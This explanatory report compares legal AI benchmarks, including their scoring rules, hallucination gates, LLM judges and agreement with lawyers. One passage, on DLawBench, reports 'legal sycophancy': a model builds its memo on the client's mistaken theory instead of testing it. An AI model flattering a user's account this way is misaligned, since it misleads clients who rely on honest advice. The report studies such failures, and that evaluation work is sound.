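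The main score, called Resolution, is the average of two others. One measures whether the memo treats the facts correctly, including those the client got wrong, and the other whether it addresses the legal issues the experts listed. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 26 models, with 0.562 out of 1. Its memos mentioned 84% of the facts, but it asked only 58% of the follow-up questions the experts considered necessary.

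In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95% of the facts and included nothing that the conversation did not support, but it scored zero on the legal issues. The client believed that his employer had underpaid his wages, and the model built its memo on that theory when it should first have established whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus. Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, in which a model uses its legal knowledge to support the client's account instead of testing it.

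Models scored lower with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients lowered scores much less. A client who argues still gives the model information. The clients who most need a lawyer's guidance may be the ones who say little, so testing only with cooperative clients would overstate models' ability.

DLawBench's standard of correctness rests on court findings, which are based on evidence from both sides that no lawyer has at a first meeting. To address this, Zhang and colleagues had a second expert check that a lawyer could discover each of the client's mistakes from the undisputed facts. The simulated clients are simpler than real ones, who may talk freely about money but avoid mentioning an affair.

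Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, and a Singapore government agency released a related test in November 2026. It uses 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law to check whether a model can recognise that information is missing (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

### The tests side by side

| Benchmark | Who sets the tasks | Where the facts and the law come from | What the graders assess | Are the tasks public? |
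|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | Harvey | Facts in a folder of files; law in the files or the model's memory | Finished documents, against every criterion | Yes, apart from 120 private tasks |
| Legal Research Bench | Practising lawyers, for Vals AI | Facts in the question; the agent must find the law | A written answer, against every criterion | Five samples; 200 more under licence |
| LegalAgentBench | Researchers, using software and human checks | The agent must find both in databases | Keywords from the answer and the steps before it | Yes |
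| APEX-Agents (law) | Corporate lawyers, for Mercor | Facts spread across files and applications | The agent's response and changed files, by criterion | Yes, the original 480 tasks |
| RedlineBench | Lawyers, for Crosby and micro1 | Contract, brief and own playbook supplied; the other side's limits hidden | Tracked changes, by criterion and against lawyers' edits | Outlines of the three deals |
| DLawBench | Legal experts, from court decisions | Facts from a simulated client; law from the model's memory | The questions asked and the final memo | Yes |

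## How is a finished document turned into a score?

When an agent submits its Crestview report, an LLM judge marks each of the rubric's 57 criteria as pass or fail. The score depends heavily on how the testers combine these verdicts. A report that meets 56 criteria scores 98.2% if the test measures the share of criteria met, and zero if it gives credit only when every criterion is met.

### Counting points and criteria

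On BigLaw Bench, where the rubrics award weighted points and deduct points for faults, Harvey calculated the score for one task as:

answer score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a memo earns 17 of 20 possible points and loses 2 for an invented date. Its answer score is 15/20, or 75%. Harvey calculated a separate source score, the share of the memo's correct statements that it backs with an accurate reference. If the rubric requires a termination fee of $10 million, the memo earns the sourcing point only if it also cites the document that proves the figure. A memo with every fact right could still have a low source score, and the partner would then have to find each clause herself.

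An average of such scores doesn't show how they are spread. When Harvey (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 in April, the model averaged 90.9%. It earned a perfect score on 45% of tasks and scored below 0.80 on about 12%.

LAB's criteria carry no weights. The simplest summary of a LAB run is the criterion pass rate:

criterion pass rate = criteria met ÷ criteria in all the tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* pools the criteria from all tasks, as Harvey's rules do, so tasks with longer rubrics count for more. If an agent meets 22 of 44 criteria on one task and all 90 on another, its pooled rate is 84%, while the average of the two task scores is 75%.

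Vals AI uses two judges. It used to count a criterion as met only if both passed it, but since version 1.1 of its leaderboard it has averaged their pass rates, which gives higher scores. If each judge failed 3.7% of the criteria, and they never failed the same one, the same documents would score 92.6% under the old rule and 96.3% under the new one.

### Counting finished tasks

LAB's headline score ignores partly finished work:

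all-pass rate = tasks on which every criterion passes ÷ all tasks

Mercor explains that this score shows how often an agent gets everything right, not how close it came when it failed. The testers also average this score over judges. Two judges grade each of the 120 private tasks, so Gemini 4 Argon's 27.08% equals 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, and at most 32 tasks can have satisfied both judges. Artificial Analysis uses three judges, so a task can be worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If one judge wrongly fails one criterion on work that should pass, the agent loses a third of the credit for that task.

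To find out how many failures were narrow, Artificial Analysis also reports a near-pass rate:

near-pass rate = tasks with at most one (or at most two) criteria missed ÷ all tasks

It counts missed criteria rather than a percentage of the rubric because the private rubrics range from 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. A 5% allowance would permit two misses on the shortest rubric and four on the longest.

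### Invented statements

A list of requirements can test whether a document contains the right things, but it is much worse at detecting errors the agent has added. A Crestview report could meet all 57 criteria and still warn that a supplier must consent to the sale when no contract requires this. No criterion would catch the mistake unless the lawyer who wrote the rubric had foreseen it. The deal team might then ask the supplier for unnecessary consent and reveal a confidential deal.

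BigLaw Bench dealt with inventions through deductions. In version 1.1 of its LAB leaderboard, which it built with Harvey, Artificial Analysis went much further. One material hallucination, an invented or unsupported statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, now sets the whole task to zero:

task score = 0 if the documents contain a material hallucination; otherwise, the share of judges who passed every criterion

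The average of these task scores is the hallucination-gated all-pass rate. The near-pass rate has the same gate. Minor hallucinations, which are real errors unlikely to change the legal interpretation, appear in the results but do not lower the scores.

Harvey's studies of lawyers' preferences are the reason for the gate. According to Artificial Analysis, lawyers in these studies named hallucinations as a primary factor when they chose between two otherwise comprehensive answers. In one system that Harvey has described for collecting such choices, three to ten lawyers compare each pair of answers, pick one and explain why. Harvey's staff then sort the explanations into four main groups: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. In a round that Harvey described in November 2025, intelligence was the main reason lawyers preferred Harvey's leading system, so the weight of any one factor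 probably depends on which systems are compared.

The preference studies justify some penalty for made-up statements. They do not show that one such statement should fail the whole task, because a lawyer who prefers a memo without made-up statements may still find the other memo useful. The argument for failing the whole task is closer to the argument for all-pass grading: if one statement about the contracts is made up, the partner has reason to check all of them.

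The check starts with an LLM judge, which compares the documents with the source files and lists statements that may be false, with quotations as evidence. A second judge then tries to dismiss each item, and only the items it cannot dismiss count. The check covers three kinds of error: contradictions of the source files, content attributed to a file that does not contain it, and specific claims about the matter with no basis anywhere in the folder. It does not cover statements about the law, so a memo that cites a nonexistent court decision can pass the check, although it may fail a criterion.

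The gate can reverse the order of two agents. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria and OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4%, but their final scores were 8.9% and 20.8%. Muse Spark averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and Astra for Law averaged 0.03. At that rate, the gate can have failed Astra for Law on no more than about 3% of the tasks checked. If Muse Spark's hallucinations were spread randomly across the tasks, only about 19% of tasks would have none, and its score could not have exceeded that even with perfect rubric results. Hallucinations probably cluster in some tasks, which would raise the limit somewhat.

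Harvey's earlier *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* divided the number of sentences with a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences in the answer. This can make a hallucination look like a small problem, since one invented consent requirement in a 300-sentence report gives a rate of only 0.3%. The same error in a longer report would give an even lower rate.

### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

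Most of the gap between the 96.30% of criteria that Gemini 4 Argon met in Vals AI's run and the 27.08% of tasks that it completed comes from multiplication. Suppose the agent has a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, roughly LAB's average per task, and suppose the misses are independent, so that missing one criterion makes another miss neither more nor less likely. The chance of meeting all 60 is then 0.963 multiplied by itself 60 times:

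0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.104

On these assumptions the agent would meet every criterion on about 10% of tasks. It would miss an average of 2.2 criteria per task (60 × 0.037), with at most one miss on about 34% of tasks and at most two on about 62%. This is why a near-pass rate can be several times an all-pass rate.

Argon's actual completion rate was more than two and a half times the predicted 10%, because misses cluster in some tasks. If an agent attempts ten tasks with 60 criteria each and misses 22 of the 600 criteria, its criterion pass rate is 96.3% however the misses are distributed. But it completes none of the tasks if it misses two or three criteria on each, and nine of the ten if all 22 misses are in one task.

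Misses cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent meets 99% of criteria on half of its tasks and 93.6% on the other half, and its misses are independent within each half. Its average is still 96.3%, but it would complete about 55% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones, or 28% overall. That is close to Argon's result, although a different mix of tasks could produce the same figure.

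Criteria within a task also depend on one another, so one mistake can cause several misses. An agent that never opens the right Pinnacle file will fail the criterion on the loss of exclusivity, and probably those on its severity and on what the buyer should do about it. With both causes combined, Argon scored as if each task had about 35 independent criteria instead of 60.

The same pattern holds for all eight agents for which Vals AI compares the two rates. If each task had 60 independent criteria, these agents would have completed between 4% and 10% of tasks, but they completed between 16% and 27%.

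The independent case is still a useful guide to how accurate an agent has to be:

| Criteria met | Average misses on a 60-criterion task | Tasks completed if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 96.3% | 2.2 | 10% |
| 98% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 98.85% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.82% | 0.1 | 90% |

To complete half of its tasks, an agent would have to cut its misses from 2.2 to 0.7 per task. To complete 90%, it could miss only one criterion in every ten tasks. If misses continued to cluster as Argon's did, criterion pass rates of about 98.0% and 99.7%, respectively, would be enough to reach these targets.

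A longer rubric also lowers the all-pass rate. Tasks in the private set have between 44 and 90 criteria. If an agent passed 96.3% of criteria and its misses were independent, it would complete 19% of tasks with 44 criteria and 3% of tasks with 90. The all-pass rate therefore partly reflects how finely the lawyers divided up the work. Splitting one issue into more criteria lowers the rate less than adding a new issue does, because an agent that handles the issue well tends to pass all its parts.

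### Should a nearly complete report earn credit?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass grading by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". A missed risk could change the price, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or come to light after the client owns the company. The partner reading the report also does not know that two risks are missing, or which contracts they are in, so she would have to repeat the whole review to find them.

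Critics of all-pass scoring can object that criteria differ in importance, that partners normally revise an associate's draft, and that the score can stay at zero while the work improves. The Crestview rubric allows a rough test of the first two objections, using four hypothetical reports to compare the scoring rules. The weighted version, with weights made up for illustration, gives one point for the severity rating on each of the nine issues, three points for each of the other 48 criteria, and minus six for an invented statement.

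| Report | Criteria met | Weighted score | All-pass, before the hallucination check | All-pass, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates one risk "medium" when the rubric requires "high" | 98.2% | 99.3% | Fail | Fail |
| Lists every amount correctly but adds them up wrongly | 98.2% | 98.0% | Fail | Fail |
| Overlooks the Pinnacle licence, failing its four criteria and the total | 91.2% | 91.5% | Fail | Fail |
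| Meets every criterion but invents a consent requirement | 100% | 96.1% | Pass | Fail |

A partner could correct the severity rating in a minute, and might even disagree with the rubric about it. The wrong total would embarrass the firm in front of the client's board, but anyone can check it by adding up the amounts in the report. The missing Pinnacle licence is dangerous because nothing in the report reveals the gap, and the buyer could pay for exclusive rights that it will lose on closing. All-pass grading gives all three reports a zero, so the critics are right that it treats errors of different seriousness alike.

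Partial credit has the opposite fault: it gives more than 91% to the report that overlooks Pinnacle, a mark most readers would take as a sign of good work. Harvey's "eight of ten" argument is correct about that report. Weights barely help, because one missed issue out of nine accounts for a small share of the points even when its criteria are worth more.

The near-pass rate does better on these examples. A report that overlooks a whole Crestview issue misses at least four criteria, so it cannot be a near pass. The reports with a wrong rating or a wrong sum would both qualify. But the remaining error in a near pass may still be serious. A report that described the Pinnacle change accurately and rated it correctly, but advised the buyer to do nothing about it, would miss only one criterion.

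The total also shows why it is hard to decide in advance how important a criterion is. An agent can get the total wrong because it made an addition error or because it never found one of the contracts. It fails the criterion either way, and only the other criteria or the document itself can show which mistake it made.

Grupen and colleagues ask agents for "reviewable" work and expect lawyers to delegate tasks and then review the results. Partners review associates' drafts in the same way, and a draft is still useful if the partner has to change one rating. For a firm that reviews everything, a useful score would reflect how long the review takes and what errors the reviewer is likely to miss. All-pass grading measures only how often the reviewer would have found nothing to correct. It suits a firm that wants to know whether it could send work out after a light check.

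The last objection, that the all-pass score moves too little, holds for weaker models. When Artificial Analysis launched its version of LAB in July 2026, 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. An agent that met 50% of criteria and one that met 80% would both be likely to score zero, so a developer who had more than halved a model's errors might see no change. The criterion pass rate is therefore more informative about weak agents. Among strong agents, the all-pass rate shows clearer differences. The eight agents in Vals AI's comparison met between 94.6% and 96.3% of criteria, but their all-pass rates ranged from 16.3% to 27.1%.

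Harvey's experience also supports partial credit. After a year of BigLaw Bench, Harvey's *Expanding Big Law Bench* named weighted scores from expert-written criteria as the company's most accurate measure of what models could do, ahead of its measures of sourcing, hallucination and retrieval. When those scores rose, Harvey could usually build better products for lawyers.

FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test that Artificial Analysis runs, uses a compromise. A program scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check, but it can fail other checks without automatically scoring zero. Lawyers could divide the criteria in a LAB rubric the same way, so that a report would score zero for overlooking the Pinnacle licence but not for giving a wrong severity rating. They would first have to agree on which criteria are blocking, and some, such as the total, would be hard to classify.

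### Qualities that a checklist cannot capture

All of these rules start from pass-or-fail verdicts. Alexander (2026) criticizes this approach in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, arguing that checking whether a point is present can hide real differences. One memo may state a legal standard, while another explains its parts, applies them to the facts, deals with competing readings and reaches a conclusion that a lawyer could defend. A criterion that only checks for a mention of the standard would pass both. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which competes with Harvey, and uses the argument to promote his company's own benchmark. His criticism still holds for criteria of that kind, but a rubric can also require the application and the conclusion, as Crestview's does by requiring a reconciliation of the definitions.

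Guha (2026) raises a broader objection in *LegalBench2* and applies it to several benchmarks, including LAB. The quality of much legal work is a matter of degree, and experts may reasonably disagree about which of two pieces is better. Adding criteria would not solve this, because each criterion reflects one lawyer's or team's answer to a question on which others may differ.

Pairwise comparison avoids the checklist by asking lawyers which of two documents they prefer. Harvey converts thousands of these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The ratings of two systems, A and B, predict how often lawyers will prefer A's work:

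chance that lawyers prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

In Harvey's published example, three models had ratings of 1500, 1469 and 1294. At those ratings, lawyers should prefer the first model's work to the second's about 54% of the time and to the third's about 77% of the time.

Researchers can compare rubric scores and preferences directly by collecting both from the same people. *JudgmentBench* contains 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices by practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks.

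Elo ratings record which document won each comparison but not by how much, so a model that is slightly better every time gets the same rating as one that is far better every time. The ratings are also purely relative. Lawyers could prefer one Crestview report to another in every comparison even if both had overlooked the Pinnacle licence.

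## Do the graders agree with practising lawyers?

No lawyer checks the LLM judge's 57 verdicts on the Crestview report before they become a score. The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by overlooking a deadline that the report states on page nine. The rubric may also reward things that lawyers care little about. Most of the evidence on LLM judges' mistakes comes from legal benchmarks other than LAB. The best evidence on rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench*, in which lawyers graded the same 30 tasks both with rubrics and by direct comparison.

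### How a judge reaches a verdict

The judge can credit only what software extracts from the submitted Word file, so it can miss things a partner would see. Vals AI's repair made tracked changes visible to the judges, and a later update to Harvey's software did the same for Word comments. Before that update, an agent that explained an edit in a margin comment, as lawyers often do, could have failed a criterion that asked for the explanation.

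The judge then rules on each criterion separately. Harvey's current software makes it set out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

An example from another benchmark shows how literal the grading is. Legal experts wrote the 12,337 criteria in *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cover 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law. In one question, a car serves as security for three debts. One creditor has a registered mortgage over it, another took it as a pledge, and a repairer has kept it because the owner did not pay the bill. The model correctly answered that the repairer is paid first, then the mortgage holder, then the pledge holder. The judge gave it 10 points for the order and 8 for each of two supporting reasons. It gave no points on three criteria that required citing particular articles of the Civil Code, because the answer cited none.

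The judge applied the rubric correctly here. A lawyer might still think article numbers are no use to a client who only wants to know who gets paid first, but she would be disagreeing with the rubric.

### How testers combine judges

A model used as a judge may favour documents written by models from the same company, a bias known as self-preference. Testers therefore usually average the scores of several judges. Harvey uses judges from different model families, and Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

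Artificial Analysis started in July 2026 with a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For version 1.1 it switched to a panel of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. It reports "minimal self-preference" and averages the three judges' scores to reduce any remaining bias.

For DLawBench, the test with simulated clients, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, but excluded each judge from grading models made by its own company. They took the median score when there were three judges and the mean when there were two.

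Excluding a judge from grading its own company's models deals with self-preference directly, but different models are then graded by different panels. If GPT-5.1 were the strictest of the three judges, OpenAI's models would be graded by a more lenient panel than everyone else's. Averaging the scores of a fixed panel treats all models alike but lets judges grade models from their own company. The Vals AI leaderboard uses judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet on 19 November 2026 models from other companies held the top eleven places. Any self-preference was too weak to put OpenAI's or Anthropic's models first.

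Some people who run LAB themselves use a cheaper judge. In the *CS224R Final Writeup*, a report from a Stanford University course, students replaced the default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini because of cost and availability. That may be good enough for comparing versions of one's own agent, but scores from a different judge are not directly comparable with the leaderboard scores.

### What one wrong verdict in a hundred does

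All-pass grading magnifies small errors by the judge in the same way that it magnifies small errors by the agent. Suppose an agent hands in a flawless report with 60 criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria at random. The chance that the report passes is:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

At an error rate of 2%, the chance falls to 30%. A perfect agent would then appear to fail most of its tasks.

Averaging the judges' scores does not solve this. If each of two judges passes the flawless report 55% of the time, the average is also 55%. Averaging steadies the score and limits the influence of an unusually strict judge, but the typical penalty remains. If the judges instead voted on each criterion before anyone decided whether the task passed, as they do on RedlineBench, a wrong failure would count only if two of the three judges made the same mistake on the same criterion.

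| Criteria each judge wrongly fails | Flawless 60-criterion report passes: judges averaged | Flawless 60-criterion report passes: three judges vote on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 55% | 98% |
| 2% | 30% | 93% |
| 5% | 5% | 65% |

The last column assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, but they probably get the same ambiguous criteria wrong, so voting would help less than the table suggests.

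Judges can also pass criteria that a report does not meet, but these mistakes affect the all-pass rate much less. If a report has three real gaps and the judge overlooks one gap in ten, it has a one in a thousand chance of overlooking all three. For a strong agent, judging errors therefore mostly lower the score.

In Vals AI's run, the judges failed 3.7% of the criteria for Gemini 4 Argon, the leading agent, so they cannot have wrongly failed more than 3.7% on its work. But if they wrongly failed even 1% of the criteria, more than a quarter of Argon's failures would be the judges' mistakes, and at 2%, more than half would be. As agents improve, judging errors make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

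A lawyer could measure this directly. With 120 private tasks and a median of 55 criteria each, a 3.7% failure rate is roughly 240 failed criteria per judge. Checking all of them at ten minutes each would take her about 40 hours.

### How often do judges match lawyers?

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish their LAB scores without a figure for how well their graders agree with practising lawyers. Vals AI shows the average of its two judges' scores, which hides how often they disagree. In July, Artificial Analysis described its single judge as well calibrated against a "frontier panel", a group of leading models. This is evidence that the judge agrees with other models, but they could all differ from lawyers in the same way.

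Even a published agreement rate would need careful reading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and warn that the usual measure, the share of identical verdicts, overstates how well judges can tell good work from bad. LAB shows why. Suppose two judges each pass 96.3% of criteria but choose which ones at random, without reading the report. They would still agree on 92.9% of criteria, because almost everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

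kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the two random judges would score about 0.

Two Chinese research groups and one covering both Chinese and US law have compared their judges with legal experts.

| Benchmark | Judge | What the experts marked | Result |
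|---|---|---|---|
| DLawBench | Panel of three leading models | 422 criteria | 95.5% agreement, kappa 0.848 |
| LexRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model | Six models' answers to 50 questions | 79.4% agreement, kappa 0.589 |
| PLawBench | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Answers to at least 10% of questions in each legal domain | Correlation with experts' scores of 0.72 to 0.86 |

The DLawBench panel differed from the experts on only about 19 of the 422 criteria, while the LexRubric judge differed on one in five. The gap could be due to the different criteria, or to LexRubric using one small model where DLawBench used three large ones. Some of the disagreement may also come from experts working quickly, since Chen and colleagues paid each of them about $1.50 per question, which covered six answers with around 19 criteria each.

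Neither result can be applied directly to LAB, where the documents are longer and the criteria often depend on several files. As a rough illustration, though, if LAB's judges wrongly failed criteria at half the rate at which DLawBench's panel disagreed with experts, a flawless report graded on 60 criteria would pass only about a quarter of the time.

Judges are more reliable when used to rank models. On LexRubric, the judge and the experts put 90% of pairs of models in the same order, even though they disagreed on one criterion in five. A judge's strictness has little effect on a ranking if it is the same for every model, but it still affects the all-pass rate. A ranking of agents on LAB may therefore be sound even if the percentages are too low.

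Chen and colleagues also repeated the grading with three other LLM judges, which agreed with the main judge on which model ranked higher in about 99% of pairs. Comparing this figure with the experts' results makes the judges look slightly better than they should, because the judges graded 18 models, including some so weak that any grader would rank them last, while the experts marked only six. Close agreement among LLM judges is also a poor substitute for a check by lawyers.

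A judge that works well on one kind of task may also do badly on another. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three candidate judges before choosing one. Three legal experts graded each sampled answer, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each candidate's scores and the experts' scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together exactly.

| Candidate judge | Case analysis | Drafting documents | Consultation |
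|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |

GPT-5.1 was the best judge of case analysis by a small margin but by far the worst judge of consultations. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3.0 Pro, which did reasonably well on all three tasks. LAB's deliverables range from memos to contracts and spreadsheets, so checking a grader on one kind would be weak evidence of how well it grades the others.

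Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. A judge that gave every answer ten points fewer than the experts did would have a correlation of 1 with them. That judge would still rank the models correctly on PLawBench, where answers earn partial credit, but a judge that strict would fail nearly every answer on LAB, which gives no partial credit.

### JudgmentBench: rubrics against direct comparison

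Unlike these checks, JudgmentBench tests the rubric itself, by measuring whether lawyers who use one can tell better work from worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released it in May 2026. Harvey supplied the tasks, and Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited most of the lawyers. Each company also has an employee among the authors.

The researchers needed documents whose order of quality they knew in advance, without relying on either grading method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 BigLaw Bench tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). For each task, the prompts differed only in the level requested, which applied to analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance all at once. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and thought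 this one realistically reflected differences in associates' work.

Fifty-one practising lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each of the three levels and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or picked the better answer in each pair. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next.

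Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order. For each task, they pooled the lawyers' judgments, ranked the three levels, and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is reversed.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation, lawyers' judgments pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
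| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rubrics barely did better than chance, which would favour the higher level half the time. Individual lawyers making pairwise comparisons picked the higher level only two times in three. The pooled result is much stronger because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and a majority of 17 is right far more often than one person.

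The rubrics did poorly mainly because their criteria rarely distinguished between the documents. On a single criterion, an excellent answer and an intermediate one earned the same points 75% of the time. The excellent answer earned more points 14% of the time and fewer 11% of the time.

GPT-5.4, judging with the same rubrics, had an additional problem. It gave better answers more points, averaging 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 from the lowest level to the highest, but it also deducted more from them for faults, averaging 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. As a result, the excellent answers had the lowest net score. When the researchers ignored the deductions, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate rose from 37% to 83%. The better answers were longer, so they probably contained more faults to deduct for.

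All eight LLM judges that the researchers tried recovered the intended order of the answers better by comparing them than by scoring them with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level 89% of the time when it compared answers and 47% of the time when it used a rubric.

### How much of the result was length?

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always picking the longer document would have identified the higher level in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers may have preferred the higher-level answers for their quality or for their length.

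In a later version of the paper, the researchers tested this by keeping the excellent answers and regenerating the weaker ones to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, and preferred it 43.7% of the time afterwards.

Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference for excellent answers. If the two answers had been equally long, lawyers would have picked the excellent one about 57% of the time, slightly above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved across the whole study. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The longer answers may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. But the gap between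 0.908 and 0.150 can no longer be used to measure how much better lawyers see quality when they compare answers.

Another limit that bears on LAB is that the study's prompts made each answer better or worse in all six respects at once, while a real memo may be thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The researchers found a similar advantage for comparison when GPT-5.4 judged mixed answers, but they did not repeat this test with lawyers.

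The rubrics were also older and much coarser than LAB's, with a median of 12 criteria against 57. One of the 30 tasks, a small version of the Crestview assignment, asks which provisions in a services agreement a change of control would trigger. Its rubric has three criteria, and two competent answers could easily tie on all of them. Crestview's rubric has several criteria for each issue, which gives it many more chances to distinguish between such answers.

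What a rubric covers matters as well as its length. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that, among those matching one of the six qualities, most were about completeness. A document could improve a great deal in judgment or nuance without earning another point, and adding more criteria of the same kind would not fix that. LAB's criteria also concentrate on whether the right facts and conclusions are present.

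### Lawyers also disagree with one another

In JudgmentBench, two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the answers, so some disagreement was inevitable. But in the few cases where several lawyers scored the same document with the same rubric, their agreement was 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate.

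Lawyers with 20 years or more in practice agreed with the intended order less often than those with four to seven years, picking the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons against 74.3%. Senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or wanted something other than what the prompt described as excellent.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what makes a good response, so a judge cannot always agree with all of them. For example, one partner may want every relevant clause quoted while another wants two pages for the board. Guha builds *LegalBench2* around such disagreement. The benchmark collects several lawyers' preferences on the same responses, across fields that include transactions, litigation, arbitration and legal aid. Guha proposes to use these preferences to build and check LLM judges and to produce a separate leaderboard for each lawyer.

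In an example on the project page for the second version of LegalBench, a litigator needs a summary of a court's decision on whether it has power over a defendant. One summary states the outcome correctly, but only after two paragraphs of procedural history, and leaves out the limits the court placed on its own reasoning. The other opens with the outcome, identifies the two decisive facts and states the ruling's limits. The grader has to predict which summary an experienced litigator would prefer.

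Most litigators would pick the same one, and a good rubric could capture the reasons. Lawyers are more likely to disagree about another of the project's examples, a contract clause that is technically correct but does not suit the client's appetite for risk. Two lawyers could judge that appetite differently, and a rubric written by either would record only its author's view. A leaderboard for each lawyer would preserve the difference, but it would make a law firm's choice harder because the firm would have to decide whose preferences counted.

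### Why keep rubrics?

A pairwise choice shows only which report a lawyer preferred, while a rubric can also show why a report failed, for example because it did not mention the loss of exclusivity in the Pinnacle licence. The partner can then look for that passage, the developer can find out why the agent missed the file, and a lawyer can dispute the criterion. Harvey could repair its private tasks because someone could identify particular criteria that no agent could meet.

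Despite their results, Yang and colleagues make a similar case for rubrics. They note that people can audit each criterion, which matters when those who rely on a system need to know what a test measures. Rubrics are also easy to reuse, because once lawyers have written one, an LLM judge can apply it to every new agent. A ranking based on lawyers' choices needs new comparisons for each agent added.

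Rubrics have another advantage on long assignments. The lawyers in JudgmentBench spent a median of less than two minutes on each choice, although the two answers typically differed in length by about 600 words. That is enough time to notice structure, clarity and apparent thoroughness, but hardly enough to check an answer against its sources. A lawyer would have to read the whole folder to notice a contract that both Crestview reports had overlooked. The lawyers who wrote the rubric had already established what the folder contained, and the judge can use their work each time. Harvey describes its criteria as a stand-in for the scrutiny of partners and clients, which is fair for omissions of this kind.

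Yang and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods by giving lawyers a rubric to guide a comparison instead of using it to add up points. For Crestview, a lawyer could first check which of the nine issues each report covered, then choose between the reports on clarity and judgment. The JudgmentBench data are public, so researchers could also write rubrics as detailed as LAB's for the same 30 tasks and test whether those match lawyers' preferences better than the original rubrics did.

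## How well do current agents score, and why do leaderboards disagree?

In late 2026, the best agents complete between a fifth and just over a quarter of LAB's private tasks. Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's leaderboard on 30 October with 27.08% and still led on 19 November. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led on 3 December with 20.8%. In the first results, which Grupen and colleagues published in May, no model completed more than 7.1%.

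| Date in 2026 | Who ran the test | Best agent so far on that test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| 9 June | Harvey | Claude Fable 5 | 13.3% |
| 7 July | Artificial Analysis, version 1.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 October | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Grok 4.7 | 9.4% |
| 30 October | Vals AI, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
| 3 December | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% |

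The source for the first October entry is DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一*, a Chinese news item about Grok 4.7's move to first place. The score beside the entry is the one Artificial Analysis still listed for Grok in December.

These scores do not form one trend because the testers changed their rules over time. Harvey launched LAB without a leaderboard because it expected the dataset to change, and it promised standards for tracking progress across those changes. Both outside testers now warn that their version 1.1 scores cannot be compared with their earlier ones, and Vals AI says its scores cannot be compared with Artificial Analysis' either.

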